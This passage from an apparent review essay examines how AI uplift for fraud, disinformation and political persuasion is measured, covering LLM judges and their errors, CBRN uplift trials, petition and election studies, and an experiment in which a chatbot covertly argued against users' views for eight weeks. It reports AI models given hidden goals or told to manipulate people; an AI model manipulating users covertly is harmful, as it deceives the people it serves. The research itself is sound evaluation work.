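Measures of targets' behaviour are closest to the harm and need the least interpretation. But a click can have an irrelevant cause, such as the formatting error in the phishing experiment. Behavioural measures also can't be used to score work that never reaches a target, such as a plan for moving stolen money.

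Crowd raters are the right people to judge whether a message seems human or threatening, since its readers would be ordinary people too. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in their persuasion experiments that crowd raters are poor at spotting falsehoods. Experts can judge a whole operation but are expensive, so the largest studies use LLM judges and have people check a sample.

### Agreement on the fraud tasks

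When nobody knows the right score, researchers can at least check whether independent scorers agree. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading if most items belong in one category. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when scorers always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose two people each label 10 of 100 messages as manipulative, but only five messages are on both lists. They agree on 90 messages and disagree on 10. Random labelling at the same rates would produce about 18.1 disagreements, so alpha is only 1 − 10/18.1, or about 0.45. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.8 is reliable and anything below 0.667 is too weak to use.

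Before scoring their fraud tasks, Mai and colleagues compared two possible AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human experts. They chose GPT-4.1, which agreed with the experts slightly more closely.

| Rubric | GPT-4.1 with experts | Experts with each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actionability | 0.721 (0.553 to 0.846) | 0.847 (0.686 to 0.938) |
| Information access | 0.787 (0.715 to 0.844) | 0.757 (0.619 to 0.832) |

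On information access, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. It did somewhat worse on actionability, but the intervals overlap so much that the gap could be chance. The paper's list of limitations describes agreement as weaker for information access, which contradicts these figures.

These values are respectable, but they measure agreement across the whole six-level scale. Refusals are easy to recognise, so a sample with many refusals would produce a high alpha even if scorers often confused levels 2 and 3, where uplift over a web search begins. Scorers can also agree on a score that is wrong.

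Estimates of rare outcomes are especially sensitive to error. The judge gave 5.6% of responses an actionability score of 4 or more. If it mistakenly gave such scores to 3% of the responses that deserved less than a 4, about half of the high scores would be wrong. Mai and colleagues accept that some may be. Experts could estimate how many by reading a few hundred of the high-scoring responses.

### Checking the judge of manipulative cues

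Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge of manipulative cues on 499 model turns from 271 conversations. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and more from experts and their own team. The judge's performance depended heavily on how clear the examples were.

The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by two to five outside professors. The researchers then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out obvious negatives. On this set, the judge matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people confirmed about 70% of the cues it reported.

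Experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captures a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople do. That may be true, but 0.15 is barely better than chance. Alpha would presumably be higher on a normal mix of messages, with more clear cases. The negative value is a reason not to use crowd workers as the standard of truth for manipulation, at least without more training.

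The judge checks every message for eight cues, so it has eight chances to produce a false positive. If it wrongly reported each cue in 1% of clean messages, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 7.7% of clean messages (1 − 0.99⁸). That is close to the 8.8% of messages it flagged when the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate.

In simulated conversations where the model was only helping a simulated person decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of messages, so at most 1.9% were false alarms. False alarms may be more common in one-sided arguments, which look more like manipulation. The rise from 8.8% to 30.3% when the researchers told the model to manipulate is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

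The researchers sensibly used the judge only on the policy conversations, where they had validated it. A warning about side effects could be an appeal to fear or just good advice, and a judge tested on arguments about railways and policing may misclassify it.

### When a judge rewards an empty answer

A model can agree to a harmful request and then provide nothing useful. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic scorers can tell such answers from harmful ones. They count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for achieving it. For each request, they collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, which were safe, off topic or useless. A scorer gets full marks on a request only if it rates all four harmful answers as more harmful than all eight harmless ones.

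None of the nearly 20 existing scorers came close to a perfect 1. The best LLM judge that worked from written instructions used GPT-4o and reached 0.750. ROUGE, an old measure that counts how many words of a reference answer appear in the answer being scored, reached 0.823.

The LLM judges' most persistent mistake was giving high harm scores to answers that promised to help but contained no harmful detail. One judge, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, was instructed to treat a bare "Sure" without harmful detail as safe, yet it gave such answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it gave 1 to a sentence that only announced a step-by-step guide and 0.667 to an answer that described methods.

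ROUGE's success is limited in significance. It needs a reference answer, which an open-ended task such as planning an influence campaign doesn't have. Empty promises are also short, so they share few words with a full answer. On off-topic answers, which are longer, ROUGE did worse than the best LLM judge (0.750 against 0.864). Yang and colleagues got a more useful result, 0.896, from a small model trained on only 300 examples, partly chosen with ROUGE.

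Some scorers made the opposite mistake. LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, gave an average score of only 0.082 to harmful answers presented as educational examples of what not to do. This could matter for fraud, because Mai and colleagues gave some of their prompts an innocent stated purpose, such as a talk on security, and models may answer in the same style. Their judge is a different model with a more detailed rubric, so it may not share this weakness, but that would need to be tested.

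### How scoring errors change the measured uplift

A judge's mistakes can hide uplift or create it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. The success rate it reports is then

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

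Suppose that 10% of people can write a workable scam plan without AI and 20% can with it. The judge passes 80% of the workable plans and 10% of the unworkable ones.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio U | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points |
| Successes the judge passes | 8% | 16% | – | – |
| Failures the judge passes | 9% | 8% | – | – |
| Reported success rate | 17% | 24% | about 1.4 | 7 points |

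A doubling of the true success rate looks like an increase of about 40%, even though the judge treats both groups identically. More than half of the reported successes in the group without AI are failures that the judge passed by mistake. The problem gets worse as success becomes rarer. With true rates of 1% and 2%, the same judge would report 10.7% and 11.4%, so the doubling would look like an increase of about 7%.

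If researchers know the two error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the group without AI, this gives (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, the correct 10%. To estimate the error rates, evaluators need a sample that people have labelled. They can't use alpha for this, because it doesn't separate failures the judge wrongly passed from successes it missed. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, however many answers the judge scores. That interval could still be about as wide as the true difference in the table.

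The correction can make the uplift estimate less accurate if the judge makes different errors in the two groups. AI-assisted plans may be more fluent than unassisted ones, and a judge may mistake fluency for quality. Suppose AI gives no uplift, and 10% of plans succeed in both groups. The judge passes 80% of successful plans in each group, but it also passes 20% of failures in the AI group and 10% in the other. The measured success rates are then 26% and 17%, a ratio of about 1.5. If researchers correct both figures with error rates measured in the group without AI, they get 23% and 10%, a ratio of about 2.3, although the true ratio is 1.

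*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this problem for comparisons between two models. It measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the groups.

The effect also occurs with real data. When one judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler found a case in the biology results where a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

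Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model separately, and the difference between them. In an uplift trial, the equivalent is to have experts label some work from every group without knowing which group it came from. This takes more work than checking the judge once, but without it, high average agreement could hide a bias in favour of the AI group.

### Specialists and limits set beforehand

Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights used specialists instead of LLM judges in their uplift study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the study, which tested an unreleased model, 527 non-experts wrote plans and 67 specialists scored them.

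One group planned with the model from the start, and another with only ordinary internet access. A third began without the model and revised its plans with it on a second day. The researchers could therefore measure both generative uplift, which is help with writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift, which is help with improving an existing one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so the second measure also includes whatever people gained from four more hours of work.

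Technical specialists scored each part of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Operational specialists, with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research and policing, judged whether the attacker could carry out the non-scientific work and avoid being caught. At least two people from each panel read every plan, and another joined if their scores were too far apart. None of them knew who had used the model, and facilitators removed phrases from the plans that could have revealed it.

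Gupta and colleagues defined their main test in advance. An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then changed the model and its content filters, and the model fell below the limits in a repeat test.

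Specialists also rated the model's instructions separately. They judged them equal to or better than an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the kind of weapon, and all four kinds exceeded the 10% limit for this measure. A study that scored only the model's output, as the fraud study did, might have raised an alarm about all four. The comparison with people who had only the internet raised concern about just one.

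Specialists can also disagree widely. For the biological plans written with the model, the technical panel put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the operational panel put it at 19.6%, perhaps because the operational specialists couldn't recognize the scientific mistakes. The framework uses the lower figure, which is reasonable if an attack needs both kinds of competence. But the result still depends on which panel is right, and nobody can check that by carrying out the plans.

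### Using these methods for social harms

Most of this design would work for fraud and disinformation. Blind scoring and a minimum effect fixed in advance are easy to adopt. On the six-level fraud rubrics, 10% of the scale would be half a level.

Separate panels would suit these harms. For fraud, one panel could judge whether a victim would believe the story, and another whether the money would get past a bank's checks. For an influence campaign, one panel could score the content and another the accounts and distribution, where Anthropic found its model weakest.

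Testing revision separately also makes sense, since organised groups, unlike beginners, already have scripts to revise. Researchers would need to add a group that revises for the same amount of time without AI.

The framework's thresholds for how likely an attack must be to succeed would be harder to copy. Gupta and colleagues based them on past cases, such as the 387 known chemical plots, 214 of which led to the use of a chemical. Fraud has far more cases, but the phishing researchers found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment.

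It is also too expensive to have specialists read every response. The fraud study produced 20,088 responses in its main design, and four readings of each would require more than 80,000 expert scores. It is cheaper to have an LLM judge score every response and specialists label a random sample from each group, plus extra cases near the threshold.

Researchers who study social harms can check specialists' judgment in one way that weapons researchers can't. Specialists could predict how many people will click on a set of phishing emails, and the researchers could then send harmless versions to volunteers and compare the results with the predictions. If the predictions were accurate, specialists' scores would deserve more trust on plans that nobody can ethically test.

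## What is missing compared with biology, chemistry and cyber

Some apparent gaps in tests of social harms are problems for every uplift trial. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners what makes these trials difficult. They contacted 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Two researchers independently sorted each transcript into themes.

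The interviews covered 16 studies. Six were mainly about biology, and seven at least partly tested whether AI could help an attacker. The median study had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly into two groups, has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 44%, so it could easily miss a smaller gain that still matters.

The table lists the nine challenges that Paskov and colleagues identified and the main solution proposed for each. The middle column gives examples from social harms.

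| Challenge | Illustration | Proposed solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A task covers only some ways of doing harm | A test of scam emails leaves out phone calls | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Ordinary tools already contain AI | Search engines show AI summaries | Agreed conventions for baselines |
| Researchers can't recruit real wrongdoers | Students stand in for fraudsters | Natural experiments, such as staggered product launches |
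| People differ in their skill with AI | A first-time user may gain little | Training, or groups balanced by experience |
| The model changes during the trial | A chatbot starts refusing halfway through | Access to a fixed version |
| The control group gets help from AI | A participant opens a chatbot at home | Monitoring, and an amnesty for people who admit it |
| Participants know whether they have AI | People without it may give up sooner | Statistical analysis afterwards |
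| Reports omit important details | A system card leaves out the time allowed | Fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results go out of date | Agents replace chatbots | Shared conventions and fixed versions, so that trials are comparable |

The fifth challenge, that a model can change mid-trial, is the only one Paskov and colleagues consider specific to LLMs. A developer can update a model without telling the researchers, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One expert's team noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more often.

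The interviews can't show whether the suggested solutions work. Fourteen of the experts worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company. But the list does show that other fields also have imperfect baselines and unrealistic participants, so the important question is whether these problems are worse in research on fraud or propaganda.

### Few people in the wrongdoer's role

Biology and cyber each have a randomised trial with more than 150 people attempting the attacker's work. No comparable trial has turned up for social harms. The phishing experiment included emails that people had edited with AI, but the researchers prepared those emails themselves, so it measured how well the emails worked and not how much the same model would help a typical beginner.

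A defender of the current tests could reply that the human is becoming unnecessary. In cyber, an agent working almost alone solved challenges that most people using chatbots could not. If a model can run a scam conversation alone, testing the model alone measures the threat well enough, and adding someone who uses the model badly might make the threat look smaller than it is.

This reply is convincing for a single email or conversation, but weaker for a long operation such as Anthropic's simulated influence campaign, where the model still needed human direction at most stages.

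Biology trials also use students and professionals rather than actual terrorists, whose motives and constraints are different. Fraud researchers can get closer to the real population by interviewing former scam workers, as Gressel and colleagues did. These workers could say which parts of the job are hard for a newcomer, and a trial could then test those parts.

### Baselines and end points

The studies of social harms compare AI with one-sided cards, laypeople, champion debaters, ordinary spam, an imagined web search and other AI models. Because these baselines differ, a reader can't compare the results to see which harm AI helps most.

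Sometimes the baseline is also AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the British study of 19 models, compared conversations with a static message written by the AI. Conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5, gains of 41% and 52%. Because both groups received AI text, these figures measure what conversation adds, not the uplift from AI.

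Biology has no single baseline either. Anthropic compares its models with the tools of 2023, while others use today's internet without AI. Paskov and colleagues found that some control groups have only basic internet search, while others can consult human experts or use different software. They recommend choosing a baseline that fits the decision and stating it clearly.

Beginners and well-funded organisations gain different amounts from the same model, so a single baseline for all social harms would be a mistake. A workable convention would be for each trial to include an unaided beginner and, where the threat model involves an organisation, a competent professional. Results would then be comparable across trials.

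The lack of clear end points is a more serious problem. Changing someone's opinion of a policy has no point of completion comparable to producing a virus or breaching a network.

But good proxies make this difference look larger than it is. The laboratory trial used a harmless virus, not a weapon, and the cyber challenges had no defenders. Fraud has a clear end point, the victim's payment. Researchers can't take people's savings, but they can count how many people hand over a small sum that the study later returns.

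Disinformation and harassment don't have as clear an outcome to measure. A campaign against public trust does not succeed at any single moment, and distress has no natural unit. Researchers therefore have to choose several outcomes in advance and accept that the choice will influence the result.

### Harm spread thinly

A biological attack could kill thousands of people at once. Propaganda and fraud usually do a little harm to each of many people, or serious harm to scattered individuals. Developers' thresholds are better suited to mass-casualty attacks than to these more dispersed harms. If AI doubled the UK's losses to romance fraud, the total would still be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

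The total harm from fraud can be measured by adding up victims' losses. A million thefts of £1,000, for example, cost victims £1 billion. Evaluators can estimate the total by multiplying the number of people reached, the share who pay and the average loss, but these numbers are hard to estimate, especially the share who pay.

Political harm isn't proportional to the number of votes changed. Changing one vote in a hundred can decide a close election but won't affect who wins a landslide. An effect that small is also hard to detect. A simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 51%. Most trials are far smaller, so a result of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out a shift large enough to matter politically.

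### Quality, volume and cost

An AI system can help a wrongdoer by improving each message, producing more messages, or lowering the cost, but these gains don't simply multiply.

Suppose a propagandist sends 1,000 messages, people read all of them, and 1% of readings persuade someone. Suppose also that AI makes each message 1.1 times as persuasive and lets the propagandist send five times as many. The numbers below are invented.

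| Situation | Messages sent | Messages read | People persuaded | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | – |
| With AI, unlimited attention | 5,000 | 5,000 | 55 | 5.5 times |
| With AI, attention for 2,000 messages | 5,000 | 2,000 | 22 | 2.2 times |
| With AI, no attention to spare | 5,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 times |

The gain is 5.5 times only if people read every extra message. If they were already reading as many as they would, the additional 4,000 messages have no effect and the only gain comes from better quality. Even the second row assumes that each reading is equally valuable, but five messages to one person would probably persuade fewer people than one message to each of five people.

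A target's attention is harder to get for some harms than for others. A political post competes with everything else on a screen. A romance scammer who already has someone's attention needs to keep up a long, patient conversation, which AI can do for little money. A harasser can flood a target with messages that are hard to ignore, at least until moderation or blocking stops them.

Early research on cost looked mainly at writing. Micah Musser's 2023 analysis of influence operations estimated that language models could cut content production costs by up to 70%, and that a model would save money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable. Models were much weaker then. Cheaper writing also reduces the total budget only slightly if distribution costs much more.

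More recent figures include the cost of reaching people. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign using LLMs would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 using traditional methods. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of producing text.

The Russia-linked site that switched to AI shows the same split between volume and quality. Its output more than doubled, with no detectable gain in persuasion per article. A trial that reported only one of these results would mislead readers, so researchers should report quality, volume and cost separately, and then estimate how many extra messages people would see.

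### Unproven proxy tasks

Biologists mostly assume that success with a harmless virus would predict success with a dangerous one. Researchers who study social harms make similar assumptions, for example that someone who installs an app would also send money. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check such assumptions but haven't yet fitted it to any data.

They would describe every task with 18 numbers. These cover the thinking involved, the knowledge required, the resources needed and the nature of the risk. A formula then turns the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score, S. Researchers would measure uplift on both tasks in many pairs and see how closely the two results correlate. Finally, a statistical model would estimate the chance that a proxy is valid from its similarity to the target:

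P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

Researchers would estimate β₀ and β₁ from the pairs. In a biology example, Vaccaro and colleagues assume values of 0.75 and 1.59, so a pair with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid.

With those assumed values, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. The published similarity formula is also flawed, because doubling the importance weights on all 18 dimensions halves the score even though the tasks haven't changed. An ordinary weighted cosine similarity would avoid this and always give identical tasks a score of 1.

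The standard for validity also varies. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (R² above 0.25), which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, even though that explains only about 6% of the variation. A proxy that weak would be little use for deciding whether to release a model.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. In the treatment groups, an AI tried to persuade each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The researchers also asked participants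 how strongly they supported the petition.

Many persuasion studies measure only support, which makes it a proxy for action. For the persuader, winning someone's support and getting their signature are very similar tasks. They involve the same topic, knowledge and tools, so they would score nearly the same on most of the 18 dimensions. With a similarity of 1, the model's assumed values would give this proxy a 91% chance of being valid.

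The results don't support this. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

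Both correlations fall short of the appendix's lower standard. But with so few conditions, their approximate 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so either true correlation could be zero or high enough to meet that standard. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to find. The test compares conditions within one pair of tasks, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues want to compare many pairs.

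Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer validity from similarity alone. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Changing minds and getting supporters to act may be different skills, and a task description written from the persuader's side can easily miss the difference.

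### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues also want to avoid running a full human trial for every new model. They would use older trials to fit an equation such as

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + …

where each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark and each β is the weight that best predicts uplift. For biology, the benchmarks might include difficult biology exams. A developer would put a new model's scores into the equation and run a human trial if the forecast crossed a set limit.

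Researchers lack the results needed to fit a forecasting equation for uplift in social harms. Of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, eight concern biological, chemical or related weapons and one concerns cyber. The British persuasion study covers enough models for a first attempt at forecasting persuasive effect, though not uplift. Researchers could fit the equation to its results for the older models and check whether it predicts the results for the newest ones.

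According to Simon, larger models in one study were more persuasive, but later training for persuasion and instructions to pack in facts both mattered more than size. A user can change the instructions without changing any benchmark score. Refusals also complicate fraud evaluations, because a capable model that refuses may score lower than a weak one that complies.

The equation also leaves out the baseline. If few people work without AI because chatbots are free, the realistic alternative to a new model is an older one. The new model's uplift over the older one could then be small even if its benchmark scores are excellent. A forecast therefore needs a date and a stated baseline as well as benchmark scores.

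### Laboratory persuasion and real elections

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effects of AI persuasion don't show up in politics, although we might expect them to if AI out-persuades champion debaters. Simon is more cautious but agrees that winning attention is harder than persuading someone who is already listening.

The November 2026 midterm elections in the United States are the main example. Spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The analysts and strategists NHPR interviewed thought the adverts made little difference,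 partly because many were absurd.

Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican advertising should have made polls overestimate them. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts. A four-point polling error could hide a one-point effect. An advert is also a much weaker test of AI than a conversation that responds to the voter's objections.

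His figures on chatbots are more informative. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 people contacted, that means 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. In the earlier American election experiment, about one participant in 25 changed how they intended to vote. If the same share of those who replied changed their vote, the campaign would gain 68 votes per 100,000 people contacted.

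The findings from the experiments and the election can therefore both be right. A chatbot may be very persuasive to someone who talks to it and have almost no effect on a population that mostly ignores it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, makes a broader version of this argument. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

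Evidence from foreign operations supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts drew attention mostly from within their own circles.

But this evidence covers only the operations that somebody caught, which may be the clumsier ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed or been stopped quietly, and that their targets have reasons not to publicise them. The Russia-linked news site ran for months before it was exposed. If an operation changed a few thousand minds without attracting attention, its effect would not be obvious from an election result.

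On its own, this reply could explain away any absence of evidence. An experiment can avoid that problem because the researchers know who received the hidden persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

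Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

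This is the best evidence so far against large covert effects, but it tests only one form of influence. People may rarely discuss an economic policy with a chatbot, so the hidden version may have had few chances to influence them. A company that secretly altered a popular chatbot could also reach many more people than any experiment. If the 1-point effect held among 10 million users, it would change about 100,000 answers.

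The result is also less informative about fraud than about elections, because a fraudster can ignore everyone who doesn't reply and doesn't need to persuade a whole electorate. A scam might be very profitable with a response rate of 1.7%, which would be poor for a political campaign.

### Ethical limits and differences between countries

Researchers can't cause serious distress, take someone's savings or interfere in an election for an experiment. They also have to be careful with deception, since a convincing test of a scam may require people not to know they are being tested. The limits are tightest for harassment, because distress is the harm itself.

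Testing is more limited in biology, though, because nobody can test a weapon on even one willing person. Many social harms can be tested in small, reversible versions. Participants can lose a bonus that the researchers later refund, or believe an invented claim until the researchers correct it at the end. Kalla's experiment shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion over weeks.

Natural experiments can fill some of the remaining gaps. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often release products in stages. If a company launched a voice-cloning tool in some regions before others, researchers could compare reports of impersonation fraud across regions. The comparison would be valid only if the company chose the order for reasons unrelated to fraud, and criminals who got around regional limits could still distort the results.

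Results from one country also generalize poorly to others. Cells grow in much the same way everywhere, but trust in charities, familiarity with scams and attachment to political parties vary. In Google DeepMind's research, participants in India often responded differently from British and American participants, and the election chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States.

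But the reasons AI persuades people may be more stable than the size of its effect. Factual claims, for example, were important in several of these studies. Stable reasons would help a developer predict which kinds of model need testing, but not how many people in a given country would pay a scammer or change their vote. Biology trials have a similar problem, since a result from students in Massachusetts may not hold for people with different training. Online experiments, however, are relatively easy to repeat in another language with local participants.

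### Where these fields are ahead

Researchers who study social harms have one large advantage. They can measure outcomes in the people an attacker would target, whereas a biology trial stops at a harmless product. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured whether people signed real petitions. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

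Their experiments drew 8,000 and 9,950 responses. A simple two-group comparison with 8,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to about 22.6%. A trial with 110 participants, which is typical of Paskov and colleagues' sample, would need a rise to 44% for the same chance. Large samples also let researchers see who is affected, for example that AI mainly moved existing supporters to sign.

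Researchers can also follow up with participants later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. This figure is more useful for assessing a lasting influence campaign than the change measured straight after a conversation.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid for their attention, so the experiments don't show what people would do with their savings or in their own time. But in biology trials, researchers can't observe even a small version of the final harm.

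A fraud or disinformation trial could combine this strength with the actor-side design that biology uses. Researchers would ask 100 people to write persuasive messages about an invented product, with half randomly assigned to use AI, and then show each writer's best message to 50 consenting readers. That would produce 5,000 purchase decisions. The analysis would still have to treat the 100 writers as the main units, because researchers would learn little from 50 readings of one message about how other writers would perform.
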